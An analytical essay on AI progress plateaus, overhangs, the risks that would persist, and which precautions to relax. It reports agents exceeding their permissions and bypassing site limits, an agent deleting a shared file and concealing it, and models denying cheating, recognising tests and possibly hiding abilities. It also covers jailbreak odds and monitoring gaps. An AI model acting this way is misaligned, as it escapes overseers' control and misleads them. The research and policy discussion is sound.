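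These numbers are rough and come from different kinds of data. But in all of them, AI multiplies the other inputs and doesn't replace them. With an *r* of 0.38, AI's help could make up for a 38% cut in *x*. If *x* fell to zero, progress would gradually stop.

The trend in TasteVal's multiplier suggests that the loop may also be getting stronger. Naam wrote that he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's report is some evidence against him, though a doubling is far short of that. But Anthropic kept most of the key evidence out of METR's public report, so it would be rash to count on AI research to make up for a serious shortage of money or chips.

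### A deliberate slowdown and its overhang

Governments or companies could also slow AI on purpose. OpenAI has suggested doing this by capping how good base models may become, as measured by their loss. If Ivanov's result applied to closed models, such a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Developers might also evade it. For example, Ivanov says a model that never writes the letter Z would have an infinitely bad loss but could still be very capable.

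A deliberate stop lasts only as long as the people who agreed to it keep to it. It could end in a day, and everyone who had been waiting would be ready to start at once. That makes an overhang more likely than after a crash, when companies first have to rebuild their teams and raise money.

Suppose everyone stops large training runs for three years, while chips improve by 49% a year and algorithms by a factor of three a year. When training resumes, the same budget buys about 90 times as much effective compute. Effective compute usually grows 15-fold a year, so the first training run would recover about 20 months of the three lost years. If companies had also kept buying chips at the old rate, that run could recover nearly all three years.

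Steven Byrnes, who doubts that language models will ever transform the world, worries that researchers who can't train larger models would put more effort into new algorithms, which he considers the more dangerous kind of progress. One reader objected that better language models also help people find new algorithms, so halting their improvement would slow that work. Byrnes said he wasn't very confident about which effect would be larger. The objection has become stronger since 2023, because AI does a growing share of the research.

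### If language models reach their limit

A limit in the method itself would be the hardest obstacle to plan around, because more chips would not help much and someone would need a new idea.

Byrnes expects this to happen, but he does not find it very reassuring. He takes the human brain as evidence that a better method exists. People can master unfamiliar subjects and build large companies, so some way of learning makes this possible, and engineers could eventually run something like it on computer chips. In 2023 he was confident that such AI would not arrive that year, and thought it probably would not arrive in 2024 either, but he said people should be less and less sure about later dates. AI research had changed beyond recognition in the previous 10 or 20 years, and he considered the next 10 or 20 long enough to invent a new method, refine it and use it on a large scale.

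Byrnes claims only that twenty years can be enough, and the history of neural networks supports this up to a point. They went from a neglected idea to the basis of ChatGPT in the ten years after 2012. But the image contest that changed people's minds that year came 26 years after the paper that popularized backpropagation, so twenty years may well be too short.

In a later essay, *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that the new method would need very little computing power to train. He guesses that one gaming graphics card might be enough. If so, the world already has far more chips than the method would need, and shortages of money or electricity would offer almost no protection once somebody had the idea. He also expects a "neuroscience overhang", in which researchers who understood the brain's basic method could quickly use the details in 100,000 existing papers. These claims all depend on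 his theory of how the brain works, which other researchers dispute.

He would be slightly less worried if language models could transform the world, because he expects their successors to depend much more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks makes AI harder to control. This difference between language models and their successors has shrunk since 2023, because developers have made reinforcement learning a major part of training language models.

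In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses Lindy's law to reach a similar conclusion. He dates the design behind language models to 2017 and modern deep learning to 2010. If the wait for an equally important discovery follows the law, there is a 25% chance of one as important as language models within three years, and a 25% chance of one as important as deep learning within about five.

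Alexander counts time only from the latest discovery and so ignores earlier gaps, including the 43 years on his own list between multilayer networks in 1967 and deep learning in 2010. If we instead assume a constant rate of four discoveries of this size in 70 years, the chance of another is 16% within three years and 44% within ten. His reply to this kind of objection is that far more people now work on AI. That should raise the odds, but the next big discovery might not supply what language models lack.

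He also expects the overhang to make any delay short. Developers took five years to get from the 2017 design to ChatGPT, mostly because they had to build ever larger models, and they now have the chips to do that quickly. If language models stop improving, Alexander expects a few months of confusion while companies try out ideas they already have. A few months seems too short. He says companies won't risk pursuing alternatives while the current method works, so those ideas will be immature when companies need them. OpenAI reportedly spent two years struggling to scale up pretraining, a method it already knew well.

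A new method could also take decades. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* wrote that if language models fell short, there would be no good reason to expect a much better method within five or ten years. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding its central algorithm, if it has one. Another reader pointed out that several alternatives to the standard design for language models perform about as well but not much better. This could mean that computing power matters more than clever design, or that all of these designs share the same flaw.

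The best reply is that computation is getting cheaper. A commenter estimated that as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime costs about $200,000, and should cost about $30,000 within five years. Many small groups could then afford experiments on that scale, which was impossible for most of AI's history. Even so, the commenter thought that, leaving aside the success of language models, this and similar reasons justified at most about a 25% chance of human-level AI within ten years.

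Byrnes gives an example of a useful idea that came late. In 1982 Judea Pearl published belief propagation, an efficient way to update many connected probabilities at once. Byrnes sees no reason why someone could not have published it in 1962, when computers could already have run it. Researchers had overlooked the idea for perhaps twenty years, and during that time nobody could have known how much longer it would take to find.

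## Which risks would remain if capabilities stopped rising?

Suppose nobody ever builds a better AI model than the best of December 2026. Companies keep selling those models, rivals catch up, and people keep finding new uses for them. Some of AI's dangers would then stop growing, but others could grow for years, depending on what drives them.

Some risks depend on how capable the best models are. For example, an AI system can't escape its supervisors' control by outwitting them until it is capable enough to do so. Other risks depend on how widely an existing ability spreads. A criminal who can't get or afford a good model this year may have one next year. Still other risks depend on how long and how heavily society relies on AI, because employers take years to change whom they hire, and people gradually lose skills they stop practicing.

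A plateau directly limits only how capable the best models are. Many risks have more than one cause, so a plateau could limit how severe a danger gets without preventing it from becoming more common.

### How the same ability reaches more people

The cost of using a model of a given ability would probably keep falling. If better chips and algorithms together cut it about 4.5-fold a year, it would fall tenfold in about a year and a half.

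Lower prices can make new crimes profitable. Suppose an automated attempt to break into a small company costs $100, works once in 100 tries and brings in $5,000 when it does. The average attempt brings in $50, so the attacker loses money. If the price falls to $10 an attempt, the attacker makes a profit even though the AI is no better at breaking in, and small companies that weren't worth attacking before become targets.

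Open-weight models would also keep improving for a while, because the best of them are some months behind the frontier and their developers could continue to catch up. The developer of a closed model can refuse dangerous requests and ban people who abuse it, but someone who has downloaded a model can retrain it to stop refusing.

The safeguards on closed models are imperfect too. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. The tracker gives a single attempt a 6.2% chance of defeating Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. Someone who made 20 attempts would have a 72% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent, but real attempts are not, and Google can block a user who keeps trying. A successful attacker also gets only as much help as the model can give, which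 a plateau would limit.

Better software around a model can make up for skills its user lacks. Attackers now use agentic frameworks, programs in which a person sets a goal and an AI agent divides it into steps, runs the hacking tools, reads the results and chooses what to do next. The agent can do this to many targets at once. Like other scaffolding, these frameworks could keep improving during a plateau.

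### Cyberattacks rose without new techniques

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. The agency pointed to freely available hacking frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, but AI let them work faster, search more thoroughly and spend less.

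The framework that got the most attention, ARTEX, came out in July as a free tool for testing an organization's defenses. Attackers adopted it within weeks, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8 after reports of abuse, but people kept copying it. By late November, 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet had been counted, and 90% of them had first appeared after the takedown. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers.

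On December 5 the FBI warned that attackers had been using such tools since at least October against governments, police forces and critical infrastructure worldwide. People still direct the attacks. The FBI did not identify the agencies attacked or the people responsible (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The US cybersecurity agency CISA says it has responded to "numerous" incidents, but doesn't say how many were actual break-ins. It agrees with the NCSC that the tools have changed the pace of attacks, not the techniques.

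Individual cases show that pace more clearly. The Hacker News reports that one group linked to the Chinese state tried to sign in to cloud accounts at more than 2,250 organizations, and in several attacks gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organization. Another group based in China targeted more than 200 organizations, including foreign ministries, and planted malware at nine.

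The clearest numbers come from Japan, where companies must report leaks of personal data to a regulator. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) cites 830 reports of unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, or 52 a day, compared with fewer than 200 a month, or seven a day, from April to June. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. AI may have contributed to the increase by removing the language barrier that used to protect Japanese companies from foreign hackers, as News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* suggests.

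The number of attacks probably rose less than the number of reports, because one attack on a shared service can affect many companies. In November a single attack on the Japanese firm Plaid led to breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). The article cites a private survey that counted 237 breaches that month, 52 of them through outside services. Before the autumn, fewer than ten breaches a month had come through such services.

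This autumn's attacks are good evidence that harm can grow quickly when existing techniques become cheaper and easier to use. The models available to attackers also improved during 2026, so the attacks don't show the effect of spread alone. But even if frontier capabilities stopped rising now, those models would keep improving until they caught up.

### Would defenders gain more from a pause?

The NCSC says that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Organizations can therefore protect themselves without waiting for a new invention, but attackers don't need better AI either. They succeed because many organizations leave old passwords, forgotten access keys and unprotected systems in place, and a plateau in AI would not fix these weaknesses.

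The NCSC's finding also covers only attacks made so far. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Specialists had reviewed the security of its design, and AISI had not planted any way in. Both Astra models broke in, though they were tested without the safeguards that the public versions have. The NCSC responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Models this good could become available without safeguards during a plateau, and ordinary security practice may then no longer stop nearly all attacks.

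Defenders would have one large advantage if models stopped improving, because a model of fixed ability can find only a limited number of the flaws in a given program, and the program's makers can use the same model to find and fix them. Suppose it can find 1,000 flaws, and the makers remove a fifth of those remaining each month. After a year, about 70 are left. If a better model instead arrives every six months and exposes another 500, the number left never settles below about 180, and it jumps to nearly 700 with each new model.

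Software makers have already begun this work. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, fixed more than 1,000 flaws in its core in one month. The Record reports that the NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse has told organizations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers flaws hidden for years.

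But a fix protects only those who install it, and attackers can study an update to learn what was wrong with the old version. Programmers also keep writing code with new flaws. The NCSC's David Chismon argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the victim's computers, while a hospital that lets an agent reconfigure its own network could lose a great deal.

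Chismon expects AI to favor attackers at least in the short term, until automated defenses mature. A plateau would give those defenses time to do so, and defenders of widely used, well-maintained software would therefore probably gain more from it than attackers. Organizations that neglect their systems would gain much less and could even be worse off than today, since AI-driven attacks are currently easy to detect and the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier.

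### Agents that exceed their instructions

AI agents also do damage that nobody intended. On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which its Claude models exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to avoid a tool's limits. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal impact, but it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

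Fortune reported that Claude sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, who marked it as spam. The model was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Stopping progress at the frontier would not prevent similar mistakes by the many weaker agents in use.

More capable models have done worse things. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A less capable model might have tried the same things and failed.

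Gray Swan has measured how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each version. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report this.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate among 20 models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot had some of the highest rates.

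These differences are partly encouraging, because cheating evidently depends a lot on how a company trains its models. Developers with high rates could therefore improve without making their models more capable. Progress has also been quick. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks in July cheated, and that most denied it when asked. The two tests used different tasks, so their results don't measure the improvement.

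Even a low rate of cheating can produce many incidents if agents do enough work. Suppose a company gives its agents 10,000 tasks a day, one in 100 offers a tempting shortcut, and an agent takes it 4.1% of the time, which makes about four incidents a day. If the company's use of agents doubles every six months for three years, it will have more than 260 a day. To keep the number at four, the cheating rate would have to fall to about 0.06%. Most incidents would be trivial, but the company would also be trusting its agents with more important work.

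A plateau would give developers time to make agents fail less often and give companies time to learn where they fail. It would not limit how many agents people use or what people let them do. I would therefore expect the number of accidents to keep rising for some years, even if each agent became more reliable.

### Young workers and other slow effects

The evidence from 2026 on whether AI is reducing young people's employment is mixed. In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total employment has not discernibly fallen.

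Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Head Topics reported in November that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. This suggests a more general cause, such as a weak economy, which could also explain part of the decline in other countries.

The French figures are what one would expect early in a slow change. Suppose people stay in an occupation for 30 years, and employers permanently cut their annual hiring of beginners by 20%. The occupation would shrink by less than 1% after one year and by about 7% after ten. It would keep shrinking until it was 20% smaller after 30 years, even if AI did not improve in that time. But the figures also fit a milder explanation, that employers are filling the same jobs with older people.

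If AI is reducing the hiring of beginners, a plateau would probably not stop it soon. Many employers are still working out what today's models can do, and they would have more reason to use these models if prices fell. But students could choose a career knowing roughly which tasks AI does well, whereas a student who begins a four-year degree now has to guess what AI will be able to do by the end of it. Schools would also have time to adapt.

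Other effects of reliance would be just as gradual. If junior programmers let AI find all their mistakes, in 15 years there may be too few experienced programmers to check its work. Nobody can yet measure this effect well, but it depends on years of habit and could happen with the models people already have.

### Would limited ability keep AI under control?

The best reason to welcome a plateau is that it could prevent a catastrophic loss of control. To escape human control for good, an AI system would probably have to hide its intentions, get past security, obtain money and computers, and keep running while people tried to shut it down. If today's models can't do all of this and no better model ever arrives, people might never face that danger.

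METR's judgment of Anthropic's models supports the first half of that argument. In July 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) as low. METR examined this claim in October, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training.

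That is a good argument for relief, because a plateau would preserve the limits on ability that METR was relying on. If progress continues, those limits offer less protection with every new model, and safeguards have to take their place. The safeguards may not be ready, since METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

A plateau would also make experience with a model more informative. If a model has run for 60 days without a serious incident, the 95% upper limit on the risk of one is still nearly 5% a day. After 1,000 days without one, the limit is 0.3%. Releasing a new model every few months partly resets that record, but during a plateau it could keep growing. A long record would be less reassuring about a model that would behave well only until it had a good opportunity to misbehave.

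However, METR was judging the risk as of July, and the plateau in this example begins with the models of December, after several months of rapid progress. In November, Anthropic also rated the risk from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low, but METR's review dates from October, so it can't be used to confirm that rating.

The conclusion also depends on tests accurately measuring what models can do, and the best models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that in 96% of cases, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. OpenAI found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in earlier models (GPT-6.2 Astra system card, discussed in Mowshowitz 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). A model that recognizes a test might behave better than usual or deliberately hide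 an ability.

Suppose someone thinks a model has a 5% chance of being capable enough to escape control, and that a safe model always passes the tests. If the tests would catch a dangerous model 80% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate to about 1%. If the model often recognizes the tests and holds back, so that the tests would catch it only 30% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 3.6%.

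Developers can also miss past incidents. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems, and found three. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a much wider search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no others as severe. This is fairly reassuring about those four incidents, but one of them went unnoticed from January until August. METR was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk at Anthropic, and private examples led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

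The level of capability an AI system needs to do great harm could also fall during a plateau. A model that already operates a power grid would need far less capability to shut it down than one that only answers questions. As companies give agents more access and connect more of them, today's models might become able to do things they can't do now.

Even if all of these worries prove unfounded, a plateau would protect us only while it lasts, and an overhang could end that protection quickly. But until then, a plateau would make this kind of catastrophe less likely than continued progress would, which is a reason for somewhat less concern.

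The table compares each risk with its level in December 2026. "Lower" means a plateau would probably reduce the risk, "hold" means the risk would stay about the same, and "fail to stop" means it could keep growing.

| Risk | Main driver | Effect of a lasting plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic loss of control | Level of the best models | Hold, if tests are right about present ability and people don't give AI much more power |
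| Attacks through undiscovered flaws in well-maintained software | Level of the best models | Lower, after defenders have worked through the backlog |
| Attacks on neglected systems | Spread | Fail to stop |
| Help with biological weapons | Level and spread | Hold for the best help available; fail to stop more people getting it |
| Accidents by AI agents | Spread and reliance | Fail to stop while use grows faster than reliability |
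| Fewer jobs for beginners | Reliance | Fail to stop, if AI is a cause |
| Loss of human skills | Reliance | Fail to stop |

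## Which precautions would a plateau justify relaxing?

People have to decide what to do about AI risk before they know whether AI progress will stall. Someone who thinks a plateau is likely has some reason to worry less, but that doesn't settle which precautions to drop. It can be worth keeping a precaution against an unlikely danger if it takes little money or effort, and precautions that take years to put in place have to be started before the danger is obvious.

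### When is a precaution worth its cost?

Decision theory offers a simple rule. Prepare when

probability of harm × loss × share of the loss that preparation prevents > cost of preparing

Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster would cost 1,000 and that a precaution costing 10 would prevent 20% of the loss. The precaution saves 200 if the danger is real, so it is worth taking whenever the probability of harm is above 10/200, or 5%. At a probability of 40%, the expected saving is 80. If signs of a plateau lower the probability to 10%, the expected saving falls to 20. Other work might reasonably come first, but the precaution is still worth taking because the expected saving is twice the cost. At 3%, the expected saving is only 6, and the money would do more good elsewhere.

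Expecting a plateau doesn't by itself bring the probability that low. If the chance of harm is 40% with continued progress and 2% with a lasting plateau, someone who is 60% sure of a plateau should put the overall chance at about 17%. Someone who is 90% sure should still put it at 5.8%, just above the threshold.

The threshold also differs between precautions. If the same protection cost 1, it would be worth buying at any probability above 0.5%. If it cost 60, the probability would have to exceed 30%, so a fall from 40% to 10% would be a good reason to give it up. People who come to expect a plateau should therefore reconsider their most expensive precautions first.

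The rule also has to account for how long a precaution takes to prepare. If it takes five years and a clear warning comes one year before the danger, anyone who waits for the warning will finish four years too late. Suppose the danger is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 20 years, and the precaution works only once it is complete. Starting now gives a 75% chance of being ready in time, starting in five years gives a 50% chance, and starting at the warning gives no chance. For a precaution that takes two months, waiting is better, because it works just as well and nobody has to prepare the precaution if no warning comes.

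Delaying precautions by five years would be safe if we knew that a plateau would last at least ten. But the length of a plateau is hard to predict, particularly if its end depends on somebody having a new idea.

### The case for relaxing

Precautions can also harm people. In 1976, the American government vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The vaccine caused a rare nerve disorder in about 450 of them, or roughly one in 100,000. Rules that delay useful AI could also do harm that is hard to see. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI to slow down, but he also gives an example of the harm delay can do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

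Compliance also costs small companies proportionally more. A $2 million audit costs a company with $10 billion in yearly sales 0.02% of its revenue, but it costs one with $10 million in sales 20%. Lawmakers can avoid most of this problem by exempting small companies. The law that Amodei proposes would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to *AI*, a newsletter article on the plan (Parekh, 2026). If capabilities plateaued, however, those companies would still have to pay to comply with rules meant for models that might never exist.

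The simple rule compares a precaution only with doing nothing, but a government with limited attention and a fixed budget also has to compare it with the alternatives. If spending the same 10 on preventing AI-assisted fraud would certainly save 30, the precaution against disaster has to save more than 30 on average, which raises its threshold from 5% to 15%. A fall in the probability of disaster from 40% to 10% would then change the choice. This is a good reason to shift effort towards present harms during a plateau, but a weaker one where a single measure, such as better computer security, reduces both present harms and the risk of disaster.

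People who follow the rule will also usually look foolish. If the probability is 5%, 19 out of 20 such preparations will be unnecessary, and the public may stop listening. *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* (Leicht, 2024) describes this as a "boy-who-cried-wolf" effect. Policymakers might take a plateau as proof that earlier warnings were false, and then distrust both the proposals and the people who made them.

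If we count the trust lost through each needless preparation as another 10, the rule's threshold rises from 5% to about 9.5%, but a probability of 10% would still just justify preparing. Leicht recommends that advocates stop presenting fast progress as certain and say openly that a plateau could happen. That would protect their credibility without dropping any precaution.

### Is AI a normal technology?

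Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed argument for calm in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and the spread of those products through society. They expect the spread to be slow even if invention is fast, because organizations have to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to get most of the benefit of electricity, since owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around electric motors. They expect AI to spread even more slowly in hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous.

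"AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean harmless. The paper argues that institutions will have decades to adapt to AI, as they did with earlier technologies, and that people can control it with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access. It also argues against restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because this would concentrate power and mean that one failure could affect everyone. It instead recommends resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks and accidents.

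This argument doesn't need a plateau, but a plateau would strengthen it by giving institutions even more time. It applies well to hospitals and schools, but much less well to criminals, who don't need a regulator's approval or a redesigned factory, and who adopted the hacking framework ARTEX within weeks. AI developers also adopt AI quickly, and their use of it to build better AI raises the most worry about losing control. If Leicht is right about adoption after a plateau, the next kind of AI might spread far faster than electricity did.

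Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the kind of calculation used above because they think nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. That is a fair objection to anyone who claims to know that the probability is 10%, but the rule only requires working out the threshold and judging whether the probability is clearly above or below it. If reasonable estimates run from 1% to 40% and the threshold is 5%, the rule can't be applied, and it makes sense to choose measures that would help whether the probability is high or low. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend much the same, so their view supports changing which precautions people take more than it supports taking fewer.

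### The case against relaxing

Leicht worries most that attention would lapse just before people needed it. With few striking new abilities in the news, politicians would lose interest in regulation, and companies might press them to remove safeguards to restart progress. An overhang could then set off very fast progress when few people were paying attention.

The evidence for this political forecast is thin. Newport's advice in 2025 that people could ignore the more extravagant claims about AI is a small example of the reaction Leicht expected. But American voters' rejection of data centers in November suggests AI can stay a political issue for reasons that have little to do with the best model's abilities. A plateau might leave plenty of support for rules about electricity bills and jobs, but little for rules about losing control of AI. Leicht also assumes a plateau would probably be temporary.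 If it weren't, a lapse in attention would do much less damage.

Supporters of precaution also point out that failing to prepare for a real danger is worse than preparing needlessly. In the example, the first gives up 200 and the second wastes 10. That is true, but on its own this argument could justify almost any precaution if the possible loss were large enough. With a possible loss of a million instead of 1,000, the threshold would fall to 0.005%. The share of the loss that a precaution prevents therefore deserves at least as much scrutiny as the size of the loss. With a loss of 1,000, a precaution that cost 10 and prevented 0.2% of the loss would save only 2 even if disaster were certain.

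Institutions are slow, which is a better reason not to wait. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of AI agents a scope, research papers and computing tools, but no scientific ideas, and told them to make progress. Within weeks, the agents had produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific errors in the part they had checked, but estimated that a full review would take them months.

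They argue that institutions take years to change while models change in months, so a safeguard designed around today's models will take effect only after newer ones have replaced them. If a rule takes three years to write and pass, and a new generation of models arrives every six months, the rule will be six generations out of date when it takes effect. They want institutions to plan for AI that keeps improving and to decide now how they would respond to particular abilities, such as reviewing research as reliably as experts do.

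Their argument implies something different for a plateau, because a three-year rule would then still fit the models it was written for. Lawmakers who had held back because the technology was changing too fast would no longer have that excuse. The shortage of people to check AI's work would remain, because existing models caused it.

A plateau would also let safety research catch up, which several AI companies now say they want. Amodei argued in September for slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up, and wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A plateau would provide that time without any agreement between rival companies or governments, but relaxing safety research because progress had stopped would waste it.

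Safety research might not catch up during a plateau. If a collapse in funding caused the plateau, safety teams would probably lose money too. Some problems may also appear only in more capable models or in different kinds of models. Leicht notes that deep learning made AI decisions hard to explain in ways that simpler algorithms had not, so methods for fixing one technology's faults may not work on the next. Research on today's models would be most useful if language models later started improving again, and less useful if a very different technology replaced them.

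Better regulators and safety research may be useful whether or not progress stops, but preparing for a plateau could still leave a government unready if progress continues. A government that expects a plateau might give 60 of its 100 specialists five-year projects. If much more dangerous AI arrives in two years, those 60 will have finished nothing. Leicht's advice to acknowledge a possible plateau also carries a risk, since a minister who hears that AI may stall has a reason to put other business first. Both risks are probably worth taking, but they are a reason to keep some people on urgent work until the evidence for a plateau is strong.

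### Which precautions depend on the next model?

Whether to relax a precaution depends largely on what it guards against. Some precautions are based on the expectation that a much more capable model will arrive soon. Others deal with models people already use, and some take a long time to carry out but would be useful whenever better AI arrived.

Anthropic's recent measures include examples of all of these. Parekh reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better classifiers (programs that detect attempted misuse), and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving over 100 more. Amodei called the voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

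| Precaution | Danger it addresses | What a lasting plateau would justify |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying the next large training run | A much stronger model arrives before its developer is ready | Relaxing it, once there is good evidence that the next model won't be much stronger |
| Emergency powers to stop a training run | The same | Keeping the power but rarely using it |
| Holding back a finished model until misuse classifiers improve | Misuse of abilities that already exist | Keeping it until they improve |
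| Fixing security flaws and protecting model weights | Theft and break-ins | Keeping it |
| Limits on what agents may do unsupervised | Accidents | Keeping them, and loosening them where agents prove reliable |
| Alignment research and training of auditors | Failures of today's AI and of whatever follows it | Continuing at a steadier pace |

Someone who expects a plateau has the best case for relaxing the precautions in the first two rows. These are also some of the most burdensome precautions for AI companies. Amodei points out that six weeks is a long time when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Parekh reports.

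The precautions against misuse and accidents should stay, and some might need strengthening, because those dangers could keep growing as more people used existing models. A plateau would remove some of the pressure to produce results within months, so researchers could take on problems that need several years. That long-term work would become less necessary only if the plateau were permanent. Within it, Leicht would prioritize regulators' expertise, access and tools, because people who understand the technology can respond to a new kind of AI that nobody anticipated when writing the rules.

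### Rules that depend on measured ability

Governments and companies could avoid some arguments about plateaus by writing rules that apply only when AI passes a measured level of capability. If progress stops below that level, such a rule requires little work beyond the measuring, and nobody has to repeal it.

Pachocki proposed a rule of this kind in November. Developers would agree on a limit based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not pass it until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. That could be a successor to the current monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. The limit would be a floor on the loss. He expected transformative new abilities to appear when OpenAI's measure reached about 0.68 to 0.70, though he didn't know what they would be.

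The effect of such a limit would depend on how fast models were improving. If the loss of a company's best base model were 0.03 above the floor, the company would reach the floor in about ten weeks at the 2026 pace that Cotra and Denain calculated for OpenAI, but would take more than 16 months at the pace of 2022 to 2025. If the loss stopped falling before it reached the floor, the rule would not restrict the company.

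But Kaplan objected that loss alone would be a poor basis for a limit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's response, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a capability score of 137 to o3's 149, so a loss limit could have stopped the weaker model and let the stronger one through. Kaplan also thought that companies could make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. The report says Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

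Kaplan would also track how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures seem right for judging a plateau too. A rule based only on loss would have counted 2024 and 2025 as close to a plateau, even though finished models were improving quickly.

Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. If one company divides a text into 20% more tokens than another, its equally good model has a loss per token of 0.58 instead of 0.70 and appears to have crossed the limit. Measuring the loss per character would fix this, and OpenAI staff replied that adjusting the measure would not be hard.

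The overhang is a more serious problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that companies could keep inventing better algorithms while the limit stopped them from training with them. If someone stole the algorithms, or a company broke the agreement, progress could jump most of the way back to its earlier trend. They still favor the proposal, because an overhang does net harm only if the later speedup outweighs the time gained, and because companies could lift the limit gradually. They would prefer to restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well.

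Once companies reached such a limit, a plateau would also be harder to recognize. Their base models would stop improving because of the limit, and outsiders could not tell from the flat curve whether the companies could have gone further without it. The curve would therefore not be a good reason to lift the limit.

### Waiting before AI improves AI

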